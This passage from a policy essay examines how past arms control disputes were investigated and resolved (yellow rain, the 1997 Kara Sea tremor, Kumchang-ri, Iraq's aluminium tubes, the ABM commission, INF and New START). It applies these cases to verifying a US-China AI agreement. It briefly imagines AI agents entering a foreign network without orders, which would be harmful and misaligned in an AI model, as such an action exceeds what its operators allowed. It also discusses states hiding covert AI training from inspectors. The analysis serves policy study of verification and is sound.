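Very little evidence now supports Haig's specific charge, but it is harder to rule out that soldiers sometimes used another chemical. Even Meselson and Robinson accept that soldiers may have used riot-control agents such as tear gas. Some Hmong reject the bee explanation. The poet Mai Der Vang, a daughter of Hmong refugees, told the National Security Archive (2022) that she was troubled by how readily others had dismissed the refugees' testimony.

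The accused governments had made matters worse. Laos and Vietnam refused to let United Nations investigators visit the alleged attack sites, so in December 1982 the investigators could neither prove nor dismiss the charge. The Soviet Union blamed toxic mould on grass that had spread after American forces sprayed Vietnam with herbicides. Scientists considered this explanation far-fetched, and it increased suspicion.

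The United States never publicly acknowledged its own team's negative findings or withdrew the charge. In 1996 the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* still presented yellow rain as a Soviet violation while arguing against a new treaty. The affair damaged American credibility even though the wider suspicion of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme was correct. Evidence that a state is cheating in one way does not confirm every other accusation against it, and Alibekov, the programme's former deputy head, doubts that it produced mycotoxins in quantity.

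### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. On 16 August 1997 the treaty's prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, reported a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. The first analysis suggested that the tremor might have occurred on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's (Ringdal, 1997, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*).

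Russia had also been active at the test site. Its atomic energy ministry told the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1997) that this work did not violate the treaty and had nothing to do with the tremor, which it called natural. Twelve days after the event, The Washington Times reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test. The US government said the event had "explosive characteristics" but that officials had reached no conclusion.

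Seismologists could check where the tremor came from without relying on Russia. A tremor sends out faster and slower waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compared the gaps recorded at two monitoring stations with those from known nuclear explosions. The tremor had come from beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres south-east of the test site.

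*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) reports that seismologists had located the event within days, in a place where it could only have been an earthquake. Yet one American official was still calling it "unresolved" in late September. On 4 November the CIA's director, George Tenet, said it was "almost certainly" not a nuclear test. The agency still would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

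The CIA may have been slow partly because activity at the site and a nearby tremor were both suspicious and seemed connected. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* (1997) reports that a panel of outside experts agreed with the agency that Russia had conducted experiments related to nuclear weapons. An analyst who knew about the activity would have found the tremor more alarming than a seismologist looking only at the waves would have.

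The error did little direct harm, but it came at a bad time for the treaty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reported that a Russian spokesman suggested the accusation was connected with the US Senate's debate on ratification. The Federation of American Scientists expected the event to play a key role in arguments over whether anyone could verify the ban. Seismologists had quickly located a very small tremor, which could have strengthened the case for verification, but newspaper readers first heard of it as possible Russian cheating. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, but senators had many other objections, so the tremor was at most a small part of the reason.

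### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, which would have broken the 1994 freeze. The large underground site looked especially suspicious because North Korea had already concealed plutonium from inspectors.

The digging had a good innocent explanation. North Korea put many kinds of facilities underground, as Quinones, a former State Department official responsible for the country, pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He believed intelligence officials had leaked the suspicion to influence American policy, and he called for an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

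North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans see it. In March 1999 it dropped the demand and agreed to visits. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States promised a pilot potato-growing project and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million, roughly the amount it had first demanded.

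The 14-member American team was at the site from 20 to 22 May and found a large, unfinished complex of tunnels, mostly bare rock, with no equipment inside. The inspectors could tell that North Korea was not running a nuclear plant there, but not what it had intended to build. State Department spokesman James Rubin said construction had not reached the stage at which they would have expected to see relevant equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999).

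The Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* considered the possibility that North Korea had removed a nuclear facility before the inspection. North Korea had months to do so after the accusation, but the unfinished rock walls make this unlikely. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000. Critics replied that North Korea could convert them later.

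The visits resolved an urgent question about one site, which probably helped to keep the 1994 agreement alive, but they did not make North Korea trustworthy in general. In October 1999 the North Korea Advisory Group (1999), made up of members of Congress, told the Speaker of the House that the threat from North Korea had grown since 1994. This concern was reasonable, and North Korea went on to test a nuclear device in 2006.

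Paying for access may also give a poor state some reason to dig another suspicious-looking tunnel, if it can get food by admitting inspectors to an empty one. But $300 million was cheap compared with a war, and the United States had few other ways to see inside the mountain.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In the years before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, spinning machines that can enrich uranium for bombs, and that Iraq wanted tens of thousands of them. Nuclear experts at the US Energy Department's laboratories and the IAEA thought the tubes were more likely for short-range rockets, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

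The tubes were one of several warning signs. Documents appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and it had shopped for magnets that might be useful in centrifuges. New buildings had appeared at sites that interested inspectors, and American officials thought Iraq was clearing sites before inspectors visited.

Iraq's past made it seem natural to suspect that it was still hiding banned weapons. The Wilson Center reports that Iraq, by its own account, used 1,800 tons of mustard gas and 740 tons of nerve agents between 1983 and 1988. It had also run a secret uranium enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and for years afterwards it denied having made biological weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Iraq truthfully said in 2002 that it had no such weapons, but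 it would have said the same if it had been hiding them.

Sanctions gave Iraq another reason for secrecy, because its attempts to buy the tubes broke United Nations restrictions even if the tubes were only for rockets. An intelligence analyst could therefore find real evidence of concealment and still be wrong about what Iraq was concealing.

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 after almost four years away. In the first two months the IAEA made 139 inspections at 106 locations, according to UN News (2003). The agency reported on 8 January that the tubes were "not directly suitable" for enriching uranium and were consistent with ordinary rockets (Washington Post (2003)). Later that month its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the Security Council for a few more months, calling them "a valuable investment in peace".

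On 7 March ElBaradei told the council that extensive investigation had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The Niger documents were not authentic. After three months of intrusive inspections, the agency had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, according to a United Nations summary. Inspections stopped on 17 March, and the American-led invasion began three days later.

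The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began and that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The team found only some chemical munitions left over from before the Gulf War. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

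### Did inspection fail in Iraq?

The nuclear inspectors were right about the tubes, the documents and the programme, and they reported their findings before the invasion. Governments therefore failed mainly in how they interpreted the evidence and acted on it. The CIA stood by its view of the tubes although many of the US government's own centrifuge experts disagreed. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, told the council that the movements the United States had presented as evidence of a clean-up could have another explanation.

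People who supported the war had serious arguments against relying on inspection. The IAEA had visited Iraq regularly before 1991 without discovering its secret bomb programme. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 only under the threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep an invasion force on the border indefinitely. ElBaradei reported difficulty arranging private interviews with Iraqi scientists. Blix could not account for large quantities of chemical agents and anthrax, and he never said that Iraq had disarmed.

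These arguments are stronger for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had a nuclear programme and equally sure that it had a biological one, and that inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of finding the first but only a 30 per cent chance of finding the second. If they found neither, the official should then have been only 31 per cent sure of the nuclear programme but still 86 per cent sure of the biological one. These figures are invented, but a nuclear programme would have been easier to find because building a bomb required large facilities and specialised equipment, while dangerous germs could fit in a small room. More months of inspection would have helped with both questions.

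People also disagree about the role of politics. A presidential commission found in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been badly wrong, but found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. On this view, the mistake was mainly analytical. That could explain why leaders believed the agencies in 2002, but not why they gave so little weight to the inspectors' findings in March 2003.

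### Evidence that could change minds

Seismologists solved the Kara Sea case fastest because stations in several countries had recorded the same waves, so they hardly had to rely on Russia's honesty. Many people had handled the yellow rain samples on the way out of a war zone, and no neutral investigator could visit the places where refugees said they had collected them. Independent laboratories still exposed the main weakness in the accusation, but only after Haig had made the accusation public.

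Going public made it harder for the Reagan administration to change its mind. If Haig had waited for a second laboratory's results, he might have had nothing to announce. The suspicion about Kumchang-ri had also leaked, but the Clinton administration wanted to preserve its agreement with North Korea, so it welcomed the finding that the tunnels were empty. The Bush administration had already moved an army to the Gulf and had little patience for an answer that meant waiting.

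A suspected AI data centre would be more like the Kumchang-ri case than the Kara Sea case. Satellite images might not show what was inside, so inspectors would probably have to visit. The visit would help only if the inspecting government was willing to accept an innocent explanation.

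## How have treaty partners settled doubts before they spread, and could that work for AI?

The United States had to negotiate for months to see the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, partly because the 1994 agreement contained no procedure for visiting a suspected site. Other treaties specified in advance who could ask a question, who had to answer it and how soon. Some of these arrangements worked well for years between governments that deeply distrusted each other.

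### The commission in Geneva

A consultative commission is a standing body in which treaty parties raise and settle doubts about compliance in private. In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to oversee the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each country sent a commissioner and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. They could discuss both violations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so one government could ask about an anomaly without accusing the other of a violation.

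The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, who had both served as the American commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that privacy had made the talks more candid. Graybeal thought it also gave the two sides time to clear up an ambiguity before outsiders called it a violation.

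By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about compliance and the Soviet Union six. One American question was about silos. The freeze barred new launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but in 1973 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. They would have broken the agreement if they were built to hold missiles, but the Soviet side said they were hardened control posts for launching missiles from other silos. The two sides discussed them through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence gathered more evidence, and in early 1977 the United States accepted the explanation and closed the case.

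Some questions ended without an agreed explanation. In 1973 and 1974 the radar of a Soviet air defence system, the SA-5, seemed to be tracking long-range missiles in flight, which could have been a first step towards a banned missile defence. The Soviet Union denied this, but the tracking stopped soon after the Americans raised the issue.

The United States also changed its behaviour. From 1973 American crews put shelters of about 250 square metres over missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked, which also hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The Americans insisted that the shelters were innocent, but they cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Data centre operators might similarly have to give up some harmless habits that look like concealment.

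The Soviet Union sometimes admitted its own failures. It had to dismantle old launchers as new missile submarines went to sea. In 1976, before the Americans could raise the matter, it acknowledged that it was behind schedule in dismantling 41 of them. It agreed to send no more of these submarines on sea trials until it caught up. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the agreed procedures but did not believe it had left the Soviet Union with too many working launchers.

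The commission could not repair a badly drafted agreement. The Soviet Union had refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans had announced their own definition. When the SS-19, a larger "light" missile, appeared, it did not violate anything the Soviet Union had signed. The commissioners left the problem to the negotiators of the next treaty, who finally agreed on a definition. The undefined terms of the Shenzhen understanding would cause the same problem.

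The commission also could not make a government give up something it wanted to keep. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, President Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had not corrected its violations despite long exchanges in the commission and his own talks with Gorbachev. But his administration may have helped weaken the commission. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission's history, argues that the administration played down its role from 1981 to 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion harder.

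### Inspections that accuse nobody

The INF Treaty of 1987 added inspectors, who mostly followed a routine. Each country could station up to 30 of them at one plant on the other's territory, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. In Utah, Soviet inspectors watched 400 to 500 vehicles leave a rocket motor plant every week. They measured only cargo large enough to contain a banned missile stage, so they learned little about the plant's other business.

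The most serious dispute at these plants arose in early 1990 at Votkinsk, where the Americans had installed an X-ray machine to check that railcars contained no banned missiles. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the images. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building on the site, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed what to do.

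On 9 March Soviet officials took the railcar away and sent out two more without scans. The American commander photographed the first and had its missile canister opened for a visual check, as the treaty allowed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to the plant, where they could see the equipment. After five days of talks the experts agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of March.

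The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections. An American team would land in Moscow and only then name the site it wanted to inspect. The Soviet side had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection lasted 24 hours. According to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, each country could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) records that inspections ended on schedule after 13 years.

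An inspecting state did not have to explain why it made one of these visits. It could therefore follow up a spy's report without revealing the report, and the host had no reason to treat the visit as an accusation.

A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has to say what it suspects. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors can spend up to 84 hours on the site under managed access, but the host may keep them outside it for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country.

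No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the treaty. The likely reasons are mostly political. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and it might clear a guilty state that had removed the evidence before inspectors arrived. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. Governments can instead take the less confrontational step of asking another member for an explanation, which is due within ten days. A first request will also seem more hostile the longer the right goes unused.

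The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, because a state cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But an AI agreement that relied on challenges alone might never produce a visit to an undeclared site. It would be better to allow each country a fixed number of visits a year, which it could make anywhere without giving a reason. China and the United States would both find this hard to accept, because inspectors could then visit buildings where secret military work is done.

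### What ended New START

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, shows how well such a routine can work and how it can fail. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, and the two updated a shared database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). At a missile base, for example, inspectors could check that a missile carried the declared number of warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

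By 2020 the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections under New START, close to the maximum allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They had also exchanged 19,852 notifications, such as messages that a missile had moved, or about six a day. The inspections and notifications continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

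The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States paused wider arms control talks. That August, Russia turned back an American inspection team, according to The Washington Times (2023). Russia complained that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors and aircrew to get visas and other documents, and the United States replied that sanctions did not prevent inspections (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*).

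The treaty had a consultative commission for this kind of practical dispute. It was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting and later cited American words and actions over Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reported. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation for the first time, because it had refused inspections. The State Department still thought Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

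Russia suspended its participation the next month but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, which the Americans denied, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. By the end of 2024, after almost two years without Russian data, the United States could not certify that Russia was complying, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year. The United States did not formally respond, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

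The war in Ukraine therefore did far more to end the inspections than any discovery about warheads. No inspector had found a secret missile. The main violation was refusing inspections, which created doubt that had hardly existed before. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise end inspections under an AI agreement and create doubt, even if both parties were complying.

Negotiators could protect inspections from some of this by, for example, exempting inspectors' visas and flights from sanctions in advance, which would at least remove one excuse. They could also put the most useful notifications in separate agreements. When the United States stopped sending Russia most New START notifications in June 2023, it continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989, according to the State Department (2023).

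### When a technical fault looks like cheating

AI inspections would produce many more small, unexplained anomalies than missile inspections did, because instruments would check thousands of computations a day. Cankaya's design for checking data centres re-runs samples of recorded work and compares the results with the record. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspecting state treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

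Excusing every fault would be dangerous too. Cankaya's design assumes that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds what it could gain. If a state would lose three times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, a 50 per cent chance of detection would deter it. But if it could pass off half of the detected cases as malfunctions, its chance of getting caught would fall to 25 per cent, which is too low to deter it.

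Cankaya proposes two remedies. Engineers would test the system before anyone relied on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two countries would also agree on steps to follow after an anomaly, each disclosing more than the last, that would reliably establish whether error or malice caused it. Cankaya does not say what the steps should be, and asks experts on nuclear, biological and chemical verification to suggest some.

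The following ladder is an illustration, not any government's proposal. Chinese inspectors check 7,000 records a week from an American data centre. Tests have shown that honest equipment produces about one mismatch in 10,000 records, so they expect fewer than one a week. One week they find 12.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | Day 1 | Technicians from both countries run known data through the recorder | The recorder works |
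| Log release | Day 3 | The operator releases technical logs for the 12 records, but not their content | All 12 came from one group of servers, just after a software update |
| Joint re-computation | Day 7 | Sealed computers re-run the 12 records with the new software, plus 300 random ones from the same servers | Ten of the 12 now match, and so do all 300 |
| Site visit | Day 14 | Engineers from both countries test the server that produced the other two | They find faulty memory and record an error |
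| Commission | Day 30 | Commissioners meet in private if the cause is still unknown | Not needed |
| Leaders | Day 45 | The two leaders decide what to do if the commissioners cannot agree | Not needed |

The early steps reveal little, so an honest operator has no strong reason to refuse them. A cheating operator could invent a software update at the second step, but would probably fail at the third, because the re-run would not reproduce the recorded work. If the operator missed a deadline, the case would automatically move to the next step, making stalling less useful.

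Investigating before raising a concern matters even when the evidence seems alarming. In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had tried to blind American satellites, perhaps with lasers. They found that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines, so the United States never had to raise the matter in Geneva.

Both sides would also need to preserve the evidence while they argued, as happened for a time with the railcar at Votkinsk. The operator could seal the suspect servers and keep their stored records. In return, the inspecting state could agree not to take precautions, such as preparing its own reserve chips, until after the site visit. Such an agreement would be harder to reach if a few weeks' delay could decide who led in AI.

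An inspecting state might abuse the ladder to collect secrets, since every anomaly would force the operator to disclose something. Another version of Cankaya's design would therefore set an agreed allowance for faults, and any faults beyond it would be treated as suspicious. The allowance would also limit how often an operator could blame malfunctions.

Cankaya's demand for a verdict of error or malice may be too strict. The two sides never agreed on why the SA-5 radar had tracked missiles, but the tracking stopped and the treaty survived. If the commissioners had needed a verdict, the Americans might have had to choose between dropping a reasonable question and accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. An AI commission could record some cases as unexplained if it kept count of them. One a year might mean nothing, but ten from the same operator would deserve a much closer look.

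### Who would judge, and on what evidence

The Standing Consultative Commission had no judge, so each government decided for itself whether an answer was good enough. In the United States, the president decided which questions to raise. This arrangement suits powerful countries, which rarely let outsiders rule on their security, but it leaves nobody to break a deadlock.

China and the United States could separate questions of fact from questions of intent. Engineers from both countries and a third country could say whether a memory chip was faulty, much as Cankaya's sealed computers release a result only when machines from all three countries agree. The two governments would still judge whether someone had caused the fault on purpose. Including a third country would also help meet Cai Cuihong's objection to rules that the United States has defined alone, but China and the United States would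 each have to believe that the third country could resist pressure from the other.

Graybeal thought protecting intelligence sources should come first, partly because a state is less likely to cheat if it doesn't know what its rival can see. Yet he knew of no case where secrecy had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. The long argument over Russia's 9M729 missile suggests he may have been too optimistic. Jointly installed recorders would avoid much of the problem, because both countries would hold the same data. If the suspicion came from a spy or an intercepted call, the inspecting state could use one of its visits that require no explanation instead of disclosing the source.

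The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could carry the first message about an anomaly. It would be most useful when AI agents do things nobody ordered. An American official who learned that an agent might have entered a Chinese network could report this within a day and promise an answer later. That would be safer than a confident denial that turned out to be wrong.

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. New START created such a habit between Washington and Moscow, whose officials exchanged routine notifications every day. If a channel carried only bad news, every message would be alarming. But neither Washington nor Beijing has to use the new channel.

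A commission could make the channel more reliable. The Standing Consultative Commission also oversaw a 1971 agreement under which the superpowers would warn each other of nuclear accidents and similar dangers. In 1975 and 1976 it negotiated a protocol to speed up those warnings. A US-China commission could start with similar work, defining what counts as an incident and setting a time limit for replies, even before the two countries agreed to limit any chips.

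### Making restraint believable

These procedures could help establish what a state has done, but a rival may worry more about what that state will do once it is far ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries if it seemed likely to develop much more powerful AI than they had. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first. The United States could reduce this danger by credibly promising not to use its lead to threaten other countries' survival, though Patell and Guest do not claim this is necessarily the best strategy.

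Promises of this kind face two problems. Powerful AI might make breaking them so advantageous that today's penalties would be trivial by comparison. Current leaders, even if sincere, may also change their minds or lose office.

Spending money to show good faith would not help much, because an aggressive state would spend it too. If such a state could gain 100 by exploiting its lead, it would pay 10 for a reassuring gesture and then exploit the lead anyway. A deposit of 120 that it would lose only by breaking its promise would deter it, while a restrained state would lose nothing.

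Patell and Guest suggest that chips could serve as the deposit. The United States could put many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked or coerced a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to overcome the host and the rival at once. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such drastic measures today.

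Their more practical suggestions are regular diplomacy, stronger congressional oversight of secret weapons and the use of force, and rules requiring American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Each would be weak on its own, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States was close to having them.

The strongest reassurance would be proof that American AI could not help overpower another country. But the rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and rule out secret ones, which would require much the same inspections as an arms control agreement. It would also have to worry about technologies the AI had helped invent, which might be dangerous even without the AI.

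Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure whether the United States will get a decisive lead or abuse it. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to make waiting seem safer than attacking. Their proposals are for the United States, but China could use many of the same methods if it took the lead.

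## What can a state do once a violation is confirmed?

Suppose that engineers have examined the servers, the commissioners have met, and no innocent explanation is left. The other country has secretly trained a model that the agreement forbids, and the inspecting state must decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, addressed this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" He argued that the risk of discovery deters a state only if it also fears that the response will do it more harm than it gains by cheating.

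Iklé's point adds a term, the chance of a response, to the rule for deterrence in Cankaya's design. Cheating is a bad bet only if:

chance of detection × chance of a response × loss from the response > gain from cheating

Suppose a state would gain 30 from cheating and lose 100 from a response, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation. If a response to detection is certain, the expected loss is 90 and the state should comply. If the state sees only a one-in-four chance of a response, the expected loss falls to 22.5, which is less than the gain from cheating. Perfect inspections would raise the expected loss only to 25, which is still less than the gain.

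### What each response costs

A government might doubt that its rival will respond because every serious response also hurts the state that makes it.

| Response | Example under an AI agreement | Cost to the state that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | A private complaint, then a public accusation | Little, but the evidence may expose a source, and the cheating can continue |
| Matching the breach | Starting its own forbidden training run | The safety that the limit was supposed to provide |
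| Sanctions | Cutting off chips, cloud services or other trade | Lost sales and probably counter-sanctions |
| Withdrawal | Leaving the agreement | Its inspectors lose access when it most needs information |
| Sabotage | Corrupting a training run or cutting the power | Retaliation in kind, and a method that may not work twice |
| Force | Bombing or seizing a data centre | Lives, and possibly a war between nuclear powers |

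Responses short of force tend to be slow or weak. American protests about the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years to work, and leaving the INF Treaty freed the United States to build similar missiles but did not remove any Russian ones. Force is faster but can lead a state to hide its programme, as when Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981.

A late response is even less useful against AI than against missiles. The Soviet Union could tear down a radar, but closing a data centre does not remove a model already trained there and copied. Sanctions that take years to hurt would punish the violation without undoing it. The inspecting state therefore needs a response it can use within its response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and answer it before it loses its position.

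### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to build such a response into an AI agreement is *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended badly, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents a plan for avoiding that race, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

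The agreement begins in 2029. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to the scenario, describes the first year roughly as follows:

1. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres publish their big purchases and sales. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents go first. By the end of the year the declarations account for every company with more than about 2,800.
2. Each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities, and analysts in many countries search the published lists for gaps.
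3. All new training runs stop. Existing models can keep answering customers, and each side fits devices in the other's data centres to check that no training is going on.
4. Investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of the compute sold. They find half of it with satellite images, and both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI compute. Research resumes in 2030, but companies must publish nearly everything about how they train models.

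The 1 per cent is optimistic by today's standards, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips, about 5 per cent of the world total, to remain untraced. Governments should do better because they could demand sales records that outside researchers can't see. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, worries that smuggling could prevent a deal that both countries want. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that even the Chinese government might not know where all of China's chips are, so it could not prove that it was complying.

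### A data centre under a dam

In one branch of the Plan A story, the Chinese Communist Party cheats by hiding an AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplying it with smuggled chips. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one four-hundredth of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Companies use about half of the world's total for AI research and development, and the gap between the hidden project and any single company is much smaller. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the limit for such projects at about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

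The plan assumes that a covert project would be slow, mainly because AI progress depends on compute. It also tries to stop the project from borrowing progress made elsewhere. Spies can steal an algorithm much more easily than a data centre, so the plan lets legal companies improve their models mostly by adding chips and holds back new algorithms. The covert researchers could not easily get help from the best legal models either, because operators would monitor what customers asked the models to do.

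A rough calculation shows what a thirtieth of the compute might mean. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, about five times as quick, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the same relationship holds for smaller projects, one with a thirtieth of the compute would be about 11 times slower. It would need 11 years for progress that would take a leading company one. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar figure, more than a decade, for a hidden share of 1.5 per cent. (Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the scenario.)

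These estimates depend heavily on how many chips the project has. Three times as many would cut the 11 years to about five. The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China could divert if it started a year before the deal. That is three times the number in the story, but it does not account for the chance of discovery. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

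Kokotajlo makes a good case that an agreement would be useful even if it missed a small hidden project. If 500,000 chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the far larger data centres that companies already own could do it in months, so having no agreement would be even more dangerous. This is a reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it does not show that the agreement would be safe. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked what would happen if researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew of it. Each could then run it secretly on a few chips, and counting data centres would no longer help much.

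Kokotajlo's team has run crisis exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about four of roughly 100 exercises, the players agreed to shut down most AI development, but the United States, China or both secretly kept a small project going. These exercises ended too early to show whether any of the projects would have succeeded.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A long agreement creates its own danger if companies keep adding chips. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times as many as in early 2029. A state that broke the agreement at that point could reach superintelligence much sooner than if nobody had signed it. The proposal is therefore that chips built after the deal should disappear if the deal collapses.

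One proposal, called mutually assured compute destruction, would give each country the power to destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do it and would use both. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Each country could also put its new data centres where the rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to take over the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips there to keep the United States from getting them. The same would happen to the American sites in Mongolia, with the roles reversed.

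Patell and Guest's idea of leaving chips in a third country as a deposit is similar, but here both countries leave one. The location of the new data centres also affects the risk of war. If they stood in Northern Virginia, China might have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them.

Kokotajlo intends the destruction of data centres as a last resort. He imagines a Chinese company that starts testing a method for letting AI systems learn continuously on the job, which could make them much more capable and break existing safety techniques. Because companies have to publish their research, other countries would notice quickly. If the Chinese regulator refused to stop the work, the United States could impose tariffs, tighten export controls or withhold an invitation to the Olympics. The United States would destroy data centres only to prevent something it feared more than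 losing its own.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that governments would have time for these steps. He calculates that by 2033 the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would take less than a day. The illustrative ladder for investigating an anomaly, which reaches a site visit on day 14, would barely fit into the time available in 2033. In 2040 time would run out before technicians had finished checking the recorder.

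### Sabotage without a treaty

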